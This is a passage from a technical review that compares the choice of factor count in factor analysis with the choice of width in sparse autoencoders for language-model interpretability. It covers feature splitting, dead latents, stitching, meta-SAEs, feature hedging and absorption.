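Removing the seventh factor changed what another factor appeared to measure. This would not happen with unrotated principal components, because the first three are the same whether the analyst keeps three or four.

Rotation removes this stability because it redistributes the loadings among all the components kept. If the analyst adds a fourth component, the first three rotated components can all change. Rotated solutions are therefore not nested, meaning that dropping a factor from the four-factor solution does not give the three-factor solution. Even the unrotated loadings can change slightly when the analyst re-estimates the communalities for each number of factors.

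Preacher and MacCallum show this with a reconstruction of Tom Swift's measurements of metal boxes. The table gives the rotated loadings of four measurements and leaves out the component for density and cost per pound, which hardly changed.

| Measurement | Three kept: first component | Three kept: second component | Four kept: thickness | Four kept: length | Four kept: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
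| Thickness | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Width | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Length | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Cross-sectional area | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

With three components, width is split between one dominated by thickness and one dominated by length. With four, width has its own component. Cross-sectional area, which is width times length, shifts from the length component to a more even split between width and length.

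This is because, going by the squared loadings, the three components account for 0.65² + 0.54², or about 71%, of the variance of width, while the four account for about 99%. The fourth component has an eigenvalue of only 0.53, more than half of which comes from width, so the eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule keeps only three. Preacher and MacCallum applied the scree test and parallel analysis to the reduced matrix, and both keep four.

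Its eigenvalue is small because the boxes' dimensions are correlated. In Preacher and MacCallum's four-factor solution, width correlates at 0.65 with thickness and at 0.57 with length, so the earlier components account for much of the variation in width.

### Too few factors

Swift's three-component solution shows what happens when an analyst extracts too few factors. With no factor for width, the remaining factors have to account for the correlations it causes, so they become mixtures of width and something else. Swift called one of these mixtures "compactness", which is a plausible name, but nobody had used that property to make the boxes. An SAE with too few latents can blend correlated features in a similar way.

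In his 1990 dissertation, *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, Fava measured the error caused by extracting the wrong number of factors or components. He simulated data with loadings of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with 4, 6 or 12 variables for each factor, and with samples of 75, 150, 225 or 450 people. He then extracted too many or too few factors by maximum likelihood, did the same with principal components, and compared the results with the correct solutions. He and Velicer later published articles on over-extraction in 1992 and under-extraction in 1996.

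Leaving out just one factor lost much of the information, and each further omission lost more. The damage was greater with maximum likelihood than with principal components. No condition consistently protected the solution, not even strong loadings or large samples. This would be expected if the missing factor is the main problem, since a larger sample only makes the estimates of the wrong model more precise.

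Fava also found that factor analysis and principal component analysis gave similar results when he extracted the right number of factors or too many, but very different results when he extracted too few. A large difference between the two may therefore indicate under-extraction, although weak loadings can also cause a large difference.

### Too many factors

Over-extraction did much less damage in Fava's simulations when the loadings were strong. With loadings of 0.6 or 0.8, it lost little information even at the largest number of extra factors. The size of the loadings mattered most, followed by the sample size and the number of variables per factor. Wood, Tataryn and Gorsuch (1996), in *Effects of under- and overextraction on principal axis factor analysis*, studied the same errors with a different extraction method and varimax rotation. They too found that under-extraction usually distorted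 the true factors more than over-extraction did, but that over-extraction could split one true factor into two.

An extra factor may also be too weak to interpret. When Preacher and MacCallum extracted a fifth factor from the box data, it had loadings of only 0.2 to 0.4, on volume, weight, surface area and cross-sectional area. These measurements depend on dimensions multiplied together, but the factor model only adds the effects of factors, so the fifth factor probably captured some of the resulting misfit. Preacher and MacCallum discarded it because it did not help them interpret the boxes.

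Their analysis of the 24 Holzinger–Swineford tests gives a less obvious example. The fifth eigenvalue is 1.014, so the eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule keeps five components, while the scree test and parallel analysis keep four factors. The four factors correspond to verbal ability, speed with numbers, spatial ability and memory. Tests from the spatial and memory groups load on the fifth component. One memory test loads 0.80, and the next three highest loadings are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.37, so a researcher could easily invent a fifth ability to explain them.

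Preacher and MacCallum conclude that the fifth component distorted the solution. However, they compared five uncorrelated components with four correlated factors, so some of the improvement may have come from changing the method and the rotation as well as the number.

### Near-duplicate questions

A few questions that ask almost the same thing can also produce a strong extra factor, which Raymond Cattell called a bloated specific. Near-copies of a question share its specific variance, and that shared variance is a common factor by definition.

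Suppose ten questions measure job satisfaction, each with a loading of 0.6. Any two should correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But three of them are "I like my job", "I am happy with my job" and "I am pleased with my job", which correlate with one another at 0.80. The first two eigenvalues are 4.55 and 1.21, so the eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule keeps two factors. With 1,000 people, the second eigenvalue of random data averages about 1.1, so parallel analysis will usually keep two as well.

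After a rotation that allows the factors to correlate, the three near-copies load 0.89 on one factor, the other seven questions load 0.60 on a second factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.67. The factor made of near-copies looks better because its loadings are higher and a total score on its three questions has a coefficient alpha of 0.92.

Strictly speaking, the rules have not over-extracted here, because the correlations do require two common factors. But the second factor exists only because the researcher asked one question three times. Ralph and colleagues give a similar warning about questionnaires, and add that counting lines of code in several slightly different ways does not provide several measures of size. The problem is hard to avoid. In their own data, one of the six factors has three measurements, with loadings of 0.87, 0.95 and 1.00, and two of these are versions of the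 same measure. A researcher cannot tell from the loadings alone whether a factor is a well-measured property or a bloated specific.

### Which error is worse

Methodologists usually prefer too many factors to too few. East Carolina University's *Review of Article on Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis* summarises the argument from an influential 1999 article by Leandre Fabrigar and others. When an analyst extracts too many factors, the loadings usually still estimate the major factors well, and few variables load highly on the extra ones. Extracting too few gives poor estimates of the factors that remain. An analyst can often recognise and discard a weak extra factor, but a blend of two real factors may look like a single real one.

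The argument that extracting too many factors does little harm depends on strong loadings and on the extra factors looking weak. Fava found that over-extraction was nearly harmless at loadings of 0.6 and 0.8, but did not extend this conclusion to 0.4, which is common in questionnaires. A bloated specific, a factor produced by near-duplicate items, looks strong, so an analyst who discards only weak factors will keep it. Splitting one factor into two can also lead a researcher to report two abilities where there is one, and later researchers may then treat them as separate.

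The best number of factors also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Merging two closely correlated factors may be acceptable in a general summary, and fewer factors can predict better when the sample is small.

Knowing whether a rule usually keeps too many or too few factors helps an analyst decide which other numbers to try. Pearson and colleagues recommend parallel analysis on the reduced matrix, and suggest also trying one more factor if each factor may have only a few variables. They suggest also trying one fewer if the analyst uses AIC, which often keeps one too many. Preacher and MacCallum advise rotating several solutions when the rules disagree and choosing the one that is easiest to interpret. That choice can be biased towards the factors the researcher expected, as the software example shows, so it is worth checking on data that wasn't used to make it.

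## What changes when a sparse autoencoder is made wider

A factor analyst who is unsure about four factors can try five and compare the results. SAE researchers also compare widths, but in much larger steps, often multiplying the number of latents by four or eight. The extra latents may replace a general latent with more specific ones, represent something the narrower SAE missed, or never activate at all.

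### Early comparisons

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on their small language model. The narrowest had a single latent for base64, a format that stores binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this "feature splitting".

One of the three latents responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third made no obvious sense until the strings that activated it most strongly were decoded and turned out to contain readable text. The digit latent raised the predicted probability of another digit much less than the letter latent did. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and two neighbouring digits would usually share a token, so the character after a lone digit is probably not a digit. The split therefore follows differences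 that matter for predicting text, which is some evidence that it isn't arbitrary.

Like rotated factor solutions, SAEs of different widths are not nested. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose split into more specific latents for machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitational physics, but some latents in the wider SAEs merged parts of several latents from narrower ones.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an idealised set of features, and that a narrower SAE gives a coarser summary of the same set. If so, the exact width matters less than it seems, because an SAE with too few latents would lose detail but not misrepresent the features. They also allowed that some features may vary continuously instead of lying along a single direction, in which case there may be no correct number to find.

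Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about one million, four million and 34 million latents on a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A single latent for San Francisco in the narrowest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the widest. But the two wider SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the narrowest SAE were related to earthquakes.

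Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often nearly always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that activate). The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents.

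Even 34 million latents did not include one for every concept Sonnet could use. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. A concept without its own latent may still be represented, since several general latents can identify it together. In their example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

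The frequency rule also makes it harder to treat the latents as facts about the network alone. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text similar to Sonnet's training text, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in Sonnet's mattered. If the SAEs' text matters, a researcher who trained an SAE on more chemistry papers would find latents for more chemical elements in the same network.

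### A power law has no elbow

If each extra latent covers a rarer concept than the last, reconstruction should improve by smaller and smaller amounts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this on GPT-4. Their SAEs keep only the k largest latents on each input, so the builder sets L0 directly. For n latents, the formula they fitted is

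error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. With 32 active latents, the formula simplifies to

error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The formula gives an error of 0.51 for 16,384 latents, 0.45 for 65,536, 0.40 for 262,144 and 0.36 for about a million. The first term is a power law, so each doubling of the width lowers it by about 11%. The second is the error that would remain at any width. Gao and colleagues suggest it may come from unstructured noise in the activations.

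A scree plot can have an elbow because a few strong factors stand out from many weak ones. A power law has no such break, since doubling the width removes the same proportion of the reducible error whether the autoencoder starts with 1,000 latents or one million. On linear axes the curve still appears to have an elbow, but its position depends on the range plotted. It appears at a much smaller width on a plot that ends at 10,000 latents than on one that ends at ten million. On logarithmic axes the power law is a straight line. The irreducible error makes the total error flatten out, but only gradually.

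*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how a power law could arise. The argument assumes that every feature is either present or absent, that all features are equally strong, and that the i-th most common occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α). A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, while a feature with one adds only the sparsity penalty λ. The best SAE with N latents therefore assigns them to the N most common features, and adding another latent lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), where p is the probability of the next most common feature. Summing these gains over all the features without a latent gives a reducible loss proportional to N^−α. The loss curve has no elbow because the feature frequencies fall without a gap, much as a scree plot has no elbow when the minor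 factors weaken gradually.

The same curve could also come from features that vary continuously. A feature such as position on a circle can take up more and more latents, each covering a shorter arc. The loss may then follow a power law even though most of the new latents belong to features that the SAE already covered. Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way, so we cannot tell from a falling error what the extra latents represent.

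Gao and colleagues point out that comparing errors across widths is also unfair. A wider SAE has more ways to choose 32 latents, so a low error is easier to reach. An infinitely wide SAE could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, without explaining anything.

### Dead latents

Many latents in a very wide SAE may never activate. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million, and 65% in the one with 34 million.

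*Med-SegLens* (2026) studies SAEs trained on a model that outlines structures in medical images, with 8, 16 or 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. Wider SAEs showed more splitting but also had many more dead latents. The paper treats the dead latents as a sign that the SAE has more latents than the network has features, though this inference may be wrong. It recommends the middle width.

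But the number of dead latents depends heavily on how the researcher trains the SAE. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could be dead without countermeasures. They initialized each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction, and added a term to the loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both changes, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents. A high proportion of dead latents may therefore be a training failure, and is weak evidence of how many features remain to be found.

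The count of dead latents may also include some that activate rarely. A latent that activates at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, has about a 43% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million. This matters most in the widest SAEs, whose latents tend to represent the rarest concepts.

### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues use an example to show why a wider SAE may gain latents without learning anything new. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and every input has one of each. The activation vector for a blue square is the direction for blue plus the direction for square.

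An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape. An SAE with nine can have one for each combination. If all six feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the two SAEs compare as follows:

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on each input | 2 | 1.41 |

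With nine latents, the activations sum to √2, the length of the blue-square vector. The wider SAE therefore has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their activations. Training will favour nine latents if the width allows it, although the network has only six features. The gap grows quickly as colours and shapes are added. Ten of each give 20 features and 100 combinations.

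"Square" has split into "red square", "green square" and "blue square". But "blue square" also descends from "blue", so it is a composition of two latents from the narrower SAE. The six latents in the narrower SAE could already express every combination, so counting only the descendants of "square" would make the split look like added detail when it is not.

Latents can also split without composition. Bussmann and Leask found a latent for weekdays in a narrow SAE and latents for Monday, Tuesday and the other days in a much wider one. The weekday direction was close to the average of the single-day directions. If the narrow SAE has no other latents that tell the days apart, the split adds information. Discovery adds a latent for something entirely new. For example, if some of the shapes had stripes, none of the six latents could represent them.

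Adding a latent to the narrower SAE helps tell these cases apart. A latent for stripes would lower the error, but a latent for "blue square" would raise it. The SAE would reconstruct every blue square twice, increasing the squared error on those inputs from 0 to 2.

### Stitching SAEs together

Leask and colleagues turned this idea into a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. All eight were trained on 300 million tokens of text with the same sparsity coefficient.

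| Width | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls by 58% over the whole range of widths. Some of that may come from the increase in L0, which goes from 35 to 44 over the first three doublings. After that L0 stays nearly constant, and the error still falls by 30% of its remaining value. Successive doublings reduce the error by 0.50, 0.33, 0.26, 0.17, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.07, so there is no obvious width at which to stop.

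To find out what the extra latents do, Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They classed a latent in the wider SAE as a reconstruction latent if its similarity to at least one latent in the narrower SAE was above 0.7, and as a novel latent otherwise.

An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the details for the two narrowest SAEs. They added each of the 1,536 latents to the SAE with 768, one at a time, and recorded whether the error fell or rose:

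| Type of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents responds to "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, so the error came partly from missing information, not just from describing things too coarsely.

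Adding reconstruction latents usually represents the same information twice, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in instead. They linked each one to all the similar latents in the narrower SAE and swapped each linked group as a whole. Some reconstruction latents, like "blue square" in the example, had several close matches in the narrower SAE. Most individual swaps raised the error, but nearly all lowered L0, making the code sparser, as expected. Leask and colleagues could move gradually from one width to the next by adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups.

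The two types of latent are not cleanly separated. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error when added, so they carried some information that the narrower SAE lacked. Bussmann and Leask call the cutoff of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The percentage of latents that count as novel therefore depends on the cutoff, but some latents lower the error wherever the cutoff is set.

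Random variation between training runs could also make two SAEs differ. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs of the same width, and 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. Only 57% of the latents in the second-narrowest SAE had such a match in the narrowest, so most of the difference between those two must come from width.

Stitching can also make an SAE look better than it is. Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from SAEs of several widths into one SAE, retrained its decoder, and got a lower error with about 40,000 latents than the ordinary SAE had with 98,304. But these combined SAEs had many more active latents. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width. A commenter on their post advised judging error and L0 together, since a lower sparsity penalty would also have reduced the error. Bussmann and Leask replied that L0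 is only a proxy for interpretability, and that stitching leaves the latents as interpretable as before.

### Taking latents apart

If the latents in a wide SAE are compositions, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. It used about four meta-latents per direction on average and explained 55% of the variance.

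The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Many meta-latents had directions close to those of latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This supports their view that latents in wide SAEs are partly built from the latents of narrow ones.

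They also tested whether the breakdowns made sense. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini written descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong options were random latents, and knowing that the answer involves science is enough to tell Einstein from an unrelated topic such as rugby. Choosing between Einstein and Isaac Newton would have been a harder test of whether the meta-latents together identify the original latent.

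The 55% figure is far higher than unrelated directions would give, so the latents clearly have a lot in common. In a 768-dimensional space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. Training would raise that somewhat, but probably nowhere near 55%.

Latents can share parts without being made up entirely of them. The nine latents in the colour example are pure compositions, and a meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two active at a time, could explain 100% of their variance. If a meta-SAE explains 55%, a typical direction of length 1 would have a shared part of length 0.74 and a remainder of length 0.67. The remainder for Einstein might be a mixture of parts too rare to have their own meta-latents, or it might equally be something specific to Einstein that cannot be broken down. The 55% is an average, so some latents may be almost pure compositions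 and others hardly composite.

Separate features might also share directions because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues suggested that such features lie close together. Latents for Einstein and Newton would then overlap even if each represented a single feature, and a meta-SAE could use that overlap to save space.

A later comparison shows how hard it is to say what percentage would count as composite. At the largest width in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), meta-SAEs explain 55% of the variance in a standard design and 42% in one that nests narrow dictionaries inside wider ones. The match with the earlier 55% for GPT-2 is partly coincidence, because these meta-SAEs were a quarter as wide as the SAEs they decomposed, whereas the GPT-2 one was about a twentieth as wide. The trend with width is more informative.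 The shared structure increased with width in the standard design, as expected from composition, but stayed about the same in the nested design.

A combination may also be a real feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues discuss a latent for "the" in physics texts. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add their effects, raising the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics. A separate direction for the combination would allow sharper predictions. The network may therefore use "the in physics" as one unit, even though a person can divide it into two ideas. Testing this would take experiments on what the network does with the direction, since, as Shi and colleagues note, a clear description in words does not show that the network uses a feature.

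### The argument against canonical units

Leask and colleagues argue against canonical units, concluding that no single SAE width gives a unique and complete dictionary of indivisible features. Their two main premises are that narrow SAEs are incomplete, because wider ones contain novel latents, and that wide SAEs have latents that a meta-SAE can break down.

The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is strong. Adding novel latents improves reconstruction, and the missing London boroughs suggest that even an SAE with 34 million latents is incomplete. Strictly, the evidence shows only that the widths tested were too small. But if the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues continues to hold, capturing the rarest concepts would require SAEs far wider than any they trained.

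The second premise is weaker. Shared structure in the decoder directions and the reconstruction latents with several close matches both suggest composition, but neither shows that the parts are more basic than the whole. In the colour example, "blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", but one can also get the direction for blue, apart from a constant, by averaging the three blue latents. Since each set can be derived from the other in this way, the arithmetic doesn't show which one the network uses. Testing a combination absent from the SAE's training data would be more revealing. If the data had no green triangles, latents for green and triangle could still reconstruct one, but latents for the other eight combinations could not do so with one active latent.

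The conclusion also depends on both problems occurring at the same width. If SAEs became complete before their latents became compositions, there would be a range of widths with neither problem. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues show step-by-step stitching only for widths from 768 to 12,288, but they ran the meta-SAE on the SAE with 49,152 latents. The two problems probably overlap. The error still falls when the width doubles from 49,152, and the commenter on the stitching post argued that at any one width, some features are split too finely while others are still too rare to have a latent. Frequent combinations can get a latent before rare features do. If blue squares appear on 1% of inputs and stripes on one in a million, a latent for blue squares reduces the loss more.

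Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very wide SAEs. Incompleteness has broader support, since Bussmann and Leask obtained similar stitching results on a third model, Pythia-410M, and Templeton and colleagues found new concepts at larger widths in Claude 3 Sonnet. The original evidence for composition comes from one SAE on GPT-2, and the nested-design comparison is the main reason to think composition occurs more widely. One clear failure is enough to refute the idea that SAEs always find canonical units, but it doesn't rule out that another training method would find them.

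The training objective does seem to matter. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 large together with a meta-SAE and penalised decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. A measure of blending between latents fell by 7.5%, while replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 3.1% instead of 2.5%. The improvement is small, but it came without changing the width. The strength of the sparsity penalty also matters. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which trained SAEs on small networks with a known task, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was adequate, but kept rising when it was weak.

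Two theoretical results suggest that better training may not remove splitting altogether. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a standard SAE must split a feature to reconstruct it accurately if the feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active at once. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies. Both results concern the method rather than the network, so a network could still have canonical units that an SAE fails to find. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether such units exist.

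## Merged and absorbed features in dictionaries that are too narrow or too wide

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE is too narrow, its latents mix in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own, which makes the latents less accurate. They call this feature hedging. The finding contradicts the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that a narrow SAE loses only detail. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but makes feature absorption more common. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific latent has taken over its role.

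### One latent for two features

Suppose a network represents two features, f₁ and f₂, as perpendicular unit vectors. f₁ occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. f₁ could be "animal" and f₂ "dog", since f₂ never occurs without f₁. Ideally, an SAE with a single latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for every mixture of the two directions and found that the minimum lies between them. The best mixture can also be calculated exactly. Assume that the SAE has tied weights, meaning that the encoder and decoder use the same direction l, of length 1, and that it has no constant vectors and no sparsity penalty. The reconstruction of x is then (l·x)l, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (l·x)². Minimising the average error means maximising the average of (l·x)², which equals lᵀMl, where

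M = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]

The entry 0.4 is the share of inputs with f₁. The other entries are the share with f₂ and the share with both, which are the same 10% of inputs. The best l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, 0.43. This is the first principal component of the activations, measured around zero instead of around their mean:

l ≈ 0.96 f₁ + 0.29 f₂

A latent for f₁ alone reconstructs "animal" perfectly but has an error of 1 whenever a dog appears, so its average error is 0.10. The mixed latent has an error of 0.08 on other animals and 0.45 on dogs, for an average of 0.07. Squaring makes one large error add more to the loss than several small ones, so the loss is lower for a latent that is slightly wrong everywhere. If f₁ occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with f₂ on 30%, the best latent is close to an equal blend, 0.76 f₁ + 0.65 f₂. A sparsity penalty does little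 to prevent this mixing in either case, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as a pure one.

Under-extraction merges factors in the same way, as it did to the width of Tom Swift's boxes. A further unit helps in both methods, but a second principal component leaves the first unchanged until the analyst rotates them, whereas a second autoencoder latent can change the first during training.

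The calculation exaggerates hedging in one respect. Without a constant vector, the best latent mixes any two features that ever occur together, even independent ones. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary SAEs with one latent and a constant vector:

| How the features occur | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independently | f₁ alone |
| f₂ only with f₁ | f₁ and about a quarter as much f₂ |
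| f₂ more often with f₁ than without | f₁ and some f₂, or f₁ alone under a strong sparsity penalty |
| f₂ less often with f₁ than without | f₁ minus some f₂ |

Even in the independent case, the SAE's constant vector included f₂ at a strength of 0.2, which is how often f₂ occurred. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the last two cases, so the missing latent had caused the mixing. It would not recover both if f₂ occurred only with f₁, because a second latent would then lead to absorption.

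### Measuring hedging in a language model

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the latents, so Chanin and colleagues tested a consequence of hedging instead. If existing latents contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, adding latents for those features should remove those parts from the existing latents.

They trained an SAE, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and continued training both versions on the same text. They compared the decoder directions of the original latents in the two versions and measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They subtracted the amount that would lie in the span of 64 random directions, then averaged over the original latents. They call this average the hedging degree, and a value above zero indicates more hedging than random variation would produce. They used decoder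 directions because absorption affects when a general latent activates but doesn't change its decoder direction.

For SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was by far the highest at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell a lot at larger widths but never reached zero.

Some of this fall may come from averaging over more latents, even if hedging is just as bad where it occurs. If each of the 64 new latents disturbed ten old ones, they could affect every latent in an SAE of width 128, but fewer than 1% of those in an SAE of width 65,536. The hedging degree also rises with the number of latents added, up to about 250, so its values are mainly useful for comparison.

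One example does look like the two-feature case. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE that had 8,192, and the new latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the most of this new direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Web pages also use "rel" for other links, so the old latent was probably more general than the new one.

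Artificial data avoid the problem of unknown features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies among them, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. They chose this width because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

Each latent received an F1 score for how well its activity matched its closest feature. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches, and 1 is perfect. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The features were linear directions by construction and the probes could detect them, but the SAEs still did not separate them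 cleanly. Stronger correlations among the features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as hedging would predict. The size of the gap between SAEs and probes is harder to interpret, because hierarchies and overlapping directions also make the task difficult.

### How a general latent acquires exceptions

Absorption needs a hierarchy, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the parent "starts with S" and the child "short". An SAE with two latents can represent them in two ways:

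| | Latent is active on | Latent adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: general latent | Every word starting with S | "Starts with S" |
| Separate: specific latent | "Short" | "Short" |
| Absorbed: general latent | Words starting with S, except "short" | "Starts with S" |
| Absorbed: specific latent | "Short" | "Short" and "starts with S" |

On the word "short", the separate solution uses two active latents, and absorption uses one. A penalty on the sum of activations also falls, as it did for the blue squares. Both solutions reconstruct every word perfectly, so even a very weak sparsity penalty favours absorption.

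Absorption requires only a small change to the encoder. If the general latent's encoder direction is "starts with S" minus "short", its input is 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", so it stays inactive on "short". Its decoder direction does not change, so the latent still looks like a good representation of the letter.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent combined both features' directions. The other two features each kept a latent that tracked only that feature.

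Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. One of its roughly 16,000 latents appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A latent for "short" activates instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the letter direction as the main latent's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Turning this latent off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the letter direction from the latent, turning it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed letter direction.

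They measure absorption on words that a linear probe assigns to the correct letter. The absorption rate is the share of these words for which none of the letter's main latents activate and one other latent, pointing partly in the letter's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. It probably understates the problem, since it excludes cases where several latents share the general latent's role or where the general latent activates only weakly.

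Width matters because an SAE without a latent for "short" cannot absorb the first-letter feature into it. As the dictionary grows, more words get their own latents, and each can take over the first-letter direction on its own inputs. If common words get latents first, as the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues suggests, the general first-letter latent would stop firing on its most common examples first. A low L0 also encourages absorption, because representing a word with one latent instead of two leaves room for another active latent.

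*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also reports that absorption increases with width and sparsity, but in SAEs of one standard design it never exceeded 7.8%. In the sparsest of these SAEs, the closest latents for a letter responded to only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other latent covered the rest. Gaps in an apparently general latent are therefore not always caused by absorption, since sometimes the SAE has no latent for the general feature.

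### Absorption and over-extraction

Absorption resembles over-extraction in factor analysis, where an extra factor can split one true factor into two. In both, specific factors or latents take over part of what a more general one represented. Some SAE splits are as easy to recognise as a split factor. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. A researcher can use the two together to detect the letter, and the distinction is sometimes useful.

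Absorption differs from over-extraction in other ways. It can occur without too many latents, since the SAE in the four-feature experiment had exactly as many latents as there were features. It also does not come from chance patterns in a small sample. Over-extraction did less damage in Fava's simulations when the samples were larger, but more data would not remove absorption, because the absorbed solution has a lower loss even on unlimited data.

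Absorption is also harder to notice than an extra factor, which often has weak loadings that the analyst can see. When a latent for words starting with S has absorbed exceptions, its examples still look convincing, because every word that activates it strongly does start with S. To find the exceptions, a researcher has to look at inputs that don't activate the latent and know in advance which ones should.

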